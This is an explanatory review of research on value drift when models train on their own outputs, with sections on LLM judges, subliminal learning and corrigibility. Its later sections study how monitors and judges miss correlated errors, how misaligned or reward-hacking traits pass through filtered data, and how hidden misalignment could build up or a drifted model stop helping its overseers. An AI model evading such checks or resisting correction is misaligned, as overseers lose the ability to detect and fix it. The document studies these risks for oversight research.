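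In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through a single run of training, which shows what each stage contributes before training is repeated. At many points in the run, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. This is a rough measure of values, because people can oppose the same policy for different reasons.

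Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching its peak, within measurement error, after 9% of the training. When it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the neutral stance came from GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the WildChat answers. One model's values can pass to another through data that developers chose for other reasons.

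Preference training on two popular datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, where the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. In the selection formula, the value therefore has almost no spread within a pair.

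To test this explanation, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised the model's support on immigration by 53 points, and SimPO, a related method, raised it by 15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, left support unchanged because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed more drift. When the opposing answers were preferred instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the model had rarely opposed the position before.

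A loop that trains a model to imitate its own answers repeats the training stage that most influences values, but with examples that already match the model's values. A loop that trains on preferences can move values further if the paired answers differ in the value they express and the labels consistently favor the same side.

### Drift towards what a model already favours

Ren and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict the finetuning study. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren's theory guarantees that biases in a model's prior (what it considers likely before it receives any data) grow when training repeats, and a DPO experiment confirmed this for a bias in answer length.

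The theory comes from research on iterated learning, in which one person teaches a second, who teaches a third, and so on. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, note that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains in 1932 to expose people's hidden biases. After enough steps, what the last person learns reflects the learners more than the original lesson.

Suppose, for example, that a model can be cautious or bold, and that its answers match its value 80% of the time. Each learner starts with a prior of 60% for caution and 40% for boldness. It reads one answer from its predecessor, works out the probability of each value, and adopts one at random with those probabilities. If the first model is bold, the second is bold with a probability of 61% and the third with a probability of 47%. For later models, the probability approaches the prior of 40%. Chazelle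 and Wang point out that this alternation between values and answers is a known sampling procedure, the Gibbs sampler, whose long-run result does not depend on where it starts.

A learner that always adopts the more probable value can overshoot its prior. If the prior probability of caution is 90%, seeing a single bold answer lowers the learner's estimate only to 69%, so every learner becomes cautious, whatever its predecessor was like.

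This theory fits well with the fading traits that Roe and colleagues observed. They added unusual traits to a model and restarted from the initial model in each cycle, so the initial model acted as the prior and weakened the traits. Under the theory, only tendencies that the prior favours should grow. The same process can therefore make an added trait fade and a built-in bias grow.

More data in each generation weakens the prior's influence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) used 50,000 passages per generation, which slowed the growth of biases but did not stop it. Chazelle and Wang prove that, in their setting, lengthening the training sessions slightly and steadily can preserve a language indefinitely. Accumulating data protects a generative model in a similar way.

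Ze Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a political bias grew when GPT-2 trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. The theory would predict this if GPT-2 already leaned that way. GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than most of the models that Roe and colleagues tested, and training only on political text gives a political bias more opportunities to show.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) also studied an association that the model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it generated itself. To write these, the model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or followed three real examples. They tested whether the model could choose a person's true profession over a similar one, such as nurse over physician. For each profession, they measured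 the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, then combined these differences into one gap.

| Training text | Gap at the start | After one more round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued biographies, restarted each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Continued biographies, weights carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Biographies from examples, restarted each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
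| Biographies from examples, weights carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |

The gap widened even with restarts, but in the second row nearly all of the increase came in the first round. That looks more like a one-time effect of generated text than compounding. It is also hard to separate from noise, since with continued biographies and restarts the gap for nurses was 49 points in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth. With weights carried over, the gap for nurses grew more steadily, from 7 points to 43, with the model increasingly better at recognising women as nurses.

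The last row seems to contradict the others, but by then the model had lost much of its ability. Its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, was about the level of guessing. When a model often guesses, its results for men and women can't differ as much.

The sampling temperature may have contributed to the bias. Proskurina and colleagues used 0.9, and any temperature below the neutral setting of 1 makes likely words even more likely. At 0.9, odds of 2 to 1 become about 2.16 to 1. This slightly favours common associations at every word, just as always picking the most probable label favours them.

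Proskurina and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that bias grows before a model's general quality declines. Perplexity improved while the gap widened, but they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easier to predict. MMLU scores also fell substantially when the model trained only on human biographies.

### When people choose the answers

A person can be the judge in such a loop, for example by sharing some outputs and ignoring others. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed a model that trains on the outputs people choose from its own work. In each choice there are K candidates, and a person picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is how much people like it. The share of x in the training data then changes by the factor

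expected value of K · e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K candidates).

Suppose there are two kinds of answer, rated 1 and 0, and people choose between two candidates. When the candidates are of different kinds, people pick the higher-rated one 73% of the time. If p is the share of higher-rated answers, each round adds about 0.46 · p(1 − p) to it. Starting from 50%, the share rises to 62%, 72% and 82% in the first three rounds and reaches 99.7% after ten, so even a mild preference can remove the alternative almost completely.

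*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarises the general result that, in the long run, an isolated model's outputs can maximise the curators' expected reward. The outputs then have very little variety, and whether the result is good depends on who the curators are and what they reward.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider two curators. The model's owner selects what the model learns from, and the public then selects which outputs stay in circulation. Their theorems cover three cases. If both sides have the same favourites, only those survive. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If there is no overlap, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. They also prove that, when preferences differ, no process of this kind can at once keep what only one side likes,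 give both sides equal influence and reach a result that does not depend on the starting distribution.

The owner's dominance in the third case is hard to derive from the mechanism. With large pools, each side's selection multiplies an answer's share by e raised to its rating. The order does not matter, so the answer with the highest total rating takes over. If the owner rates three answers 1, 0 and 0.8, and the public rates them 0, 1 and 0.8, the third answer takes over although neither side rates it highest. An owner may still dominate in practice by filtering more strictly than the public does.

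A small test with GPT-2 does not resolve this. The public wanted texts of five or six words, but the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The model settled at around four words, which could be a compromise or what the owner wanted, depending on which range is correct.

These results concern a single model, but models on the web often learn from one another's output. Zhang and colleagues show that stronger curation can then backfire. For example, curation might make a model's answers one unit kinder and one unit longer in every round. A second model learns from these answers, and its output enters the first model's training data, bringing back half of the extra length. Each extra unit of length lowers kindness by 0.8 units. Kindness rises by 1 in the first round, but as the extra length builds up to 2 units, kindness settles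 at 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is lower than it would be without curation.

The paper's numerical example also reverses the effect, but its loop would never settle, because one kind of deviation grows by a factor of 1.64 each time around. The image experiment is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Raising the share of curated data from 50% to 60% improved the first generator by its own standard when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the second. In a setting where more of the data came from the second, the same increase made the first generator worse, because some of the additional curated images had been chosen for cool colours.

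### When the users change too

Falahati and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed, whereas the lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues (2025) allows them to change. In their account, a model learns beliefs from human text and expresses them to its users. Some users adopt these beliefs and write them down, and the next model learns from what they wrote. The human data that should anchor the next model then contain some of the previous model's output.

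Suppose that 80% of a model's answers support some policy, but only 50% of its users do. In each round, retraining moves the model 30% of the way towards its users, while conversations with the model move the users 5% of the way towards it. Both end up at about 54%. Anyone who compared them at that point would find no gap, even though it closed partly because the users moved towards the model.

In this example the two sides meet between their starting points, so neither has become more extreme. For that to happen, something else would have to push them, such as the preference for the newest answers in the DPO experiment. Roe and colleagues suggest that the loop and such a preference could be connected, because people who often talk to a model may come to prefer its way of answering. Qiu and colleagues support their hypothesis with data on earlier model changes and a simulation in which language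 models update their beliefs from text in their prompts. Such a simulation can show that the loop is possible, but not how strongly it affects real users.

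## Would the drift be noticed, and what would correct it?

In a simple example, two equally large clouds of points lie on a line, with horses on the left and deer on the right. Over many small steps they move towards each other, merge and separate again. They may have passed through each other, leaving the horses on the right, or met and turned back, leaving the horses on the left. If the clouds have the same shape, the unlabelled data are identical at every step in both cases. After the clouds separate, a classifier that labels the left one "horse" is right if they turned back and always wrong if they passed through each other, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which happened.

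This drift moves each class only a short distance per step, unlike the overnight swap of cat and dog labels. So small steps alone do not guarantee that self-training can track it.

### Assumptions that settle the question

In Chen and colleagues' formal setting, every domain has its own labelling function, a rule that gives the right label for each input. The definition doesn't relate one domain's function to the next, so a theory has to add an assumption about how they are related.

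One such assumption is that some classifier does well on every domain along the way. When the two clouds merge, even the best classifier is wrong half the time, and the bound of Kumar and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. If the clouds always keep a gap between them, a model can keep track of which is which as long as the steps are small. Another assumption is covariate shift, under which the right label for an input never changes. That excludes the crossing, because a point on the left would have to remain a horse. Fixed and unequal class shares would also help, because if 60% of the animals were always horses, the larger cloud would be the horses.

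All three assumptions are doubtful for values. Suppose someone asks a language model to write a resignation letter, and the model can either write it at once or first ask about the person's savings. Opinions about which is better can change while the requests stay the same, so the covariate shift assumption may fail. There may also be no gap, since two people can send the same request and need different answers. And nobody knows in what share of conversations a model should defer to the user.

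### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can still estimate accuracy from unlabelled data if they accept such assumptions. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested this on a radar used to detect ships and buoys among echoes from the sea. They wanted to retrain a detector only when its performance had dropped, partly because needless retraining on wrong pseudo-labels can accumulate errors.

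The shift in predicted labels is a proven lower bound on the error rate. If 10% of echoes come from ships and the detector labels 30% as ships, at least 20% of its labels must be wrong. The true error could be as high as 40%, if the detector missed every ship and all its detections were false. A shift of zero doesn't rule out errors, because a detector that always swaps two equally common classes still predicts the right shares.

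The simplest estimate of the detector's accuracy is its average confidence. This measures the distance between the detector's output probabilities and its own labels. No other set of labels would be closer, so the estimate tends to be too high. Zang and colleagues instead measure the distance to the labels in the training data, assuming that each class is as common as before.

The data came from 71 hourly recordings made off Yantai, China, over three days in November 2022, with one type of simulated target added. Each of eight detectors was trained on one recording and tested on the other 70. With two classes, error rates estimated from average confidence were off by 32 percentage points on average, with low and high error rates weighted equally. The new method's estimates were off by 3.8 points, and those from a version that limits the influence of extreme outputs were off by 2.2. With five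 classes, these figures rose to 38, 9.5 and 6.2 points.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on the class shares staying nearly constant, as they probably do for a radar watching fixed buoys. If the share of ships rose from 10% to 30% and a fully confident detector labelled everything correctly, the method would estimate an error of 20% instead of zero. It would also estimate zero error if a fully confident detector swapped two equally common classes, even though every label was wrong.

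### What a check with labels costs

A random sample of correct labels avoids these assumptions. For n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more:

Pr[|measured − true| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²).

| Margin of error, with 95% confidence | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 |
| 2 points | 4,612 |
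| 1 point | 18,445 |

The number of labels needed does not depend on how much data the model labels, so about 740 are enough for a thousand images or a billion. That figure is for the worst case, and if accuracy is near 95%, about 75 labels give a similar margin by the usual approximation.

Repeated checks need more labels per check than a single check does. For all of 20 successive checks to be within 5 points of the true error rate with 95% confidence, each needs about 1,340 labels. On the rotated digits, error grew by a little under half a point per round, so comparing each check with the previous one would almost certainly miss the growth. Measured from the first round, the growth exceeds the two checks' combined margin of 10 points after a little more than 20 rounds.

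The labels used to check a model's accuracy have to be fresh, since last year's labels only show how well it handles last year's data. The examples to label also have to be chosen at random. Labelling the apps that a malware detector is least sure about is a good way to train it, but those apps don't represent its overall accuracy. If developers use a set of labels to decide when to stop training, they need another set for an unbiased final check.

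A small labelled sample can also control which machine labels enter training. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's uncertainty about each new label with its uncertainty about known mistakes. If the model is more certain of a new label than of 97 out of 99 known mistakes, that is good evidence that the label is right. The method keeps the expected share of wrong labels among those it accepts below a chosen limit. With a 5% limit on a set of hard mathematics problems, 4.7% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method.

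The proof requires the labelled sample and the new data to come from the same distribution. The method did well in the researchers' tests under distribution shift, but the guarantee does not cover those tests. If the data drifts between rounds of self-labelling, each round would need its own labelled sample for the guarantee to hold.

### Why a value is harder to check

A random sample of a language model's conversations may miss the ones that matter most. If one conversation in 1,000 is about stopping a prescribed medicine, a sample of 740 has a 48% chance of containing none. Testers can write such conversations themselves, but they then choose what to look for, and the result no longer estimates how often the model goes wrong in use.

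Scoring is also less reliable. Suppose graders judge whether each answer is too flattering, and they mislabel 20% of the answers that are and 20% of those that aren't. A real increase of 10 percentage points in overly flattering answers then looks like an increase of 6, and measuring it as precisely as with perfect graders takes almost three times as many labels. If the graders' standards shift with the model, as they could under the lock-in hypothesis, more labels do not help.

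### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models can grade far more answers than people can, but they may share the mistakes of the model they check. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5.

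In that example, both models are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Used as a judge, one model would miss more than half of the other's mistakes. It would also flag correct answers on 4.5% of all questions. In total it would flag 9% of answers, which would look like an accurate estimate of the true error rate of 10%, even though half of the flagged answers were correct.

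Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key. Similarity and accuracy were measured separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is justified, because better models also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

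Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their early 2025 study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how alike today's models are in their values. They also note that they found correlations and could not make a model less similar to test for a cause.

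In another experiment from the same paper, stronger models learned from the labels of weaker ones and gained more on tasks where the two initially made different mistakes. A judge that differs from the trained model may therefore be better at both finding and correcting errors.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

An audit can also examine the training data instead of the model. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, limits what such an audit can find. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any references to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more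 often than before. Number sequences also passed on misaligned behaviour.

Gisler and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a strong preference for one animal to paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences on other subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral copy. The increase was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

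Later studies differ on how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a model that had learned to like wolves named them in 50% of answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The figure before training was 9%.

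In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights. They also varied what the student had in common with the teacher, which writes the numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference ended up higher than every control student's, and the median increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase in those cases |
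|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs but is usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for three animals. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for unusually high results, so they were more likely to find rare cases. Most of their models were also very small, with 160 million parameters.

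Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A statistical comparison with data from a neutral model might therefore detect some cases that a search for suspicious words would miss.

Other results from October 2026 make the effect look broad but irregular. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new tasks. In one of them, summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. The paper also presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the model worse at the task. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack transferred in an agent task, though the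 results depended on the exact setup. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a different colour more than for the same one. Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the change.

Traits transfer most strongly when a model trains on its own output, because teacher and student share their starting weights. But these experiments cover a single generation, and when Roe and colleagues ran many cycles, most traits faded or stayed the same. Subliminal learning is better evidence that filtering the data cannot guarantee a clean model than evidence that traits grow over repeated cycles. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly.

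### Changes between released versions

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a model without access to its training. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from six families on ten dilemmas, including the resignation letter. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Every model answered each dilemma in 21 wordings, with the options in both orders, and an answer counted only if the model's choice stayed the same when the order changed.

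From the oldest to the newest version, the weight on autonomy fell in five of the six families and the weight on equity rose in five. When Mitic and colleagues shuffled the order of versions within each family, they rarely found a trend as strong as the real one (p = 0.013). Most of the fall in autonomy came from two low-stakes dilemmas, the letter and a request for satire. DeepSeek's oldest version chose autonomy in 18 of 27 valid answers to these, and its newest in 1 of 35. On high-stakes dilemmas, Grok chose autonomy more often in its newest version than in its oldest, rising from 0 of 41 answers to 15 of 37.

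The weights add up to one, so a fall in autonomy means a rise elsewhere, and the fall and the rise are only partly separate findings. The low-stakes result also rests on two situations. Still, the 21 wordings make it unlikely that the trend comes from one odd phrasing.

The comparison cannot show why the models changed. Between versions, developers may change the training data, the written principles, the human graders and the model's size all at once. The trend could come from a deliberate decision, from model-written training data, or from pressures that all the companies face. Mitic and colleagues state that their data are observational and don't identify a mechanism. To isolate the effect of self-training, a developer would have to train the same version twice, once with model-made labels and once with human labels, and compare the two.

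### Would a model help repair its own drift?

If developers find a shift, they can reset the weights, restart each cycle from the initial model, stop training earlier or keep original data in the mix. All of these tie the model to an earlier state, so they cannot fix a fault the model had from the start. People might still correct such a fault if the model is corrigible in the broad sense that Christiano (2017) describes in *Corrigibility*, meaning that it helps them find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

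Most agents would want successors that share their own preferences, so a distortion in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent would want successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that systems that start close enough to being corrigible become more so. If so, slow drift is manageable unless it becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility.

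The earlier error recursion makes the conditions clearer. Let x be the distance from the overseer's preferences, b the new drift per round and c the share of the distance that the model and its overseers correct:

x(t+1) = (1 − c)·x(t) + b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.2, x settles at 5, which is safe if the model stays corrigible up to a distance of 10. With b = 3, x would settle at 15, so it passes 10 in the fifth round, and after that the model may stop helping. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the model starts inside the basin and correction outpaces the drift.

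The argument also requires the correction to work against every kind of drift that matters. If nobody can detect some part of the drift, c is zero for that part, and a hidden drift of one unit per round in a constant direction reaches 10 units after ten rounds. Christiano calls the argument informal and grants that a learned form of corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* builds on this weakness. It compares AI development to testing a cargo ship on a lake, which reveals leaks but not how the hull will hold up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers can fix every fault they see, while others appear only once the system has more control or has thought more about its goals. The model may be no better than its developers at predicting those later faults, and training against a visible fault may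 only hide it. The essay accepts that each repair helps a little. Its pessimistic conclusion depends on there being many serious faults that testing cannot reveal.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine whether repeated correction could make hidden faults more common. Suppose that 5% of a large population of AI agents drift in each round, and a test catches 90% of those, which are then corrected. If the misses are random, the next test catches most of the missed agents, and about 0.6% of the population is misaligned at any time. If the test misses the same kind of agent every time, those agents accumulate to almost 10% of the population after 20 rounds.

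Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents and found that alignment fell only logarithmically with the number of rounds, because selection also removed the agents that drifted fastest. How far it fell depended heavily on how many agents started with a very low tendency to drift. In a second toy model, every correction also made the detector slightly less accurate, so misalignment could build up unseen. This stopped when distorting the detector carried a large enough penalty, as it might if the detector relied on something the model needs for its work.

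Clymer and colleagues also point out a gap in the argument for drift. An aligned model is a special case that random changes might destroy, but so is a misaligned model that passes every test. The argument works only if hidden misalignment is much more common among possible models than alignment, which nobody has tested. In their experiment, a Llama model hardly drifted, and GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They think the drift hypothesis is probably false for the language models of the time, but leave it open for more capable ones.

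The "Supervising AIs improving AIs" agenda, which Pope describes, concerns a more specific case, in which a model cleans its own training data and might remove texts it considers implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group, it may remove more of the favourable texts about that group, which would make the next model more biased. This can happen without hidden goals if the filter errs in the same direction each time, like the judge in the selection formula.

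Pope notes that each standard test set measures a tendency that somebody already thought of, such as toxic language. The agenda instead proposes to collect many texts from the old and new versions of the model, group them by content and have a language model describe each group. If 90% of the texts in a group of positive statements about geese come from the new version, training has probably made the model more likely to write positively about geese. This method could reveal a change that nobody was looking for, provided the change appears in the sampled texts and the model describing the groups does not have the same blind spot.
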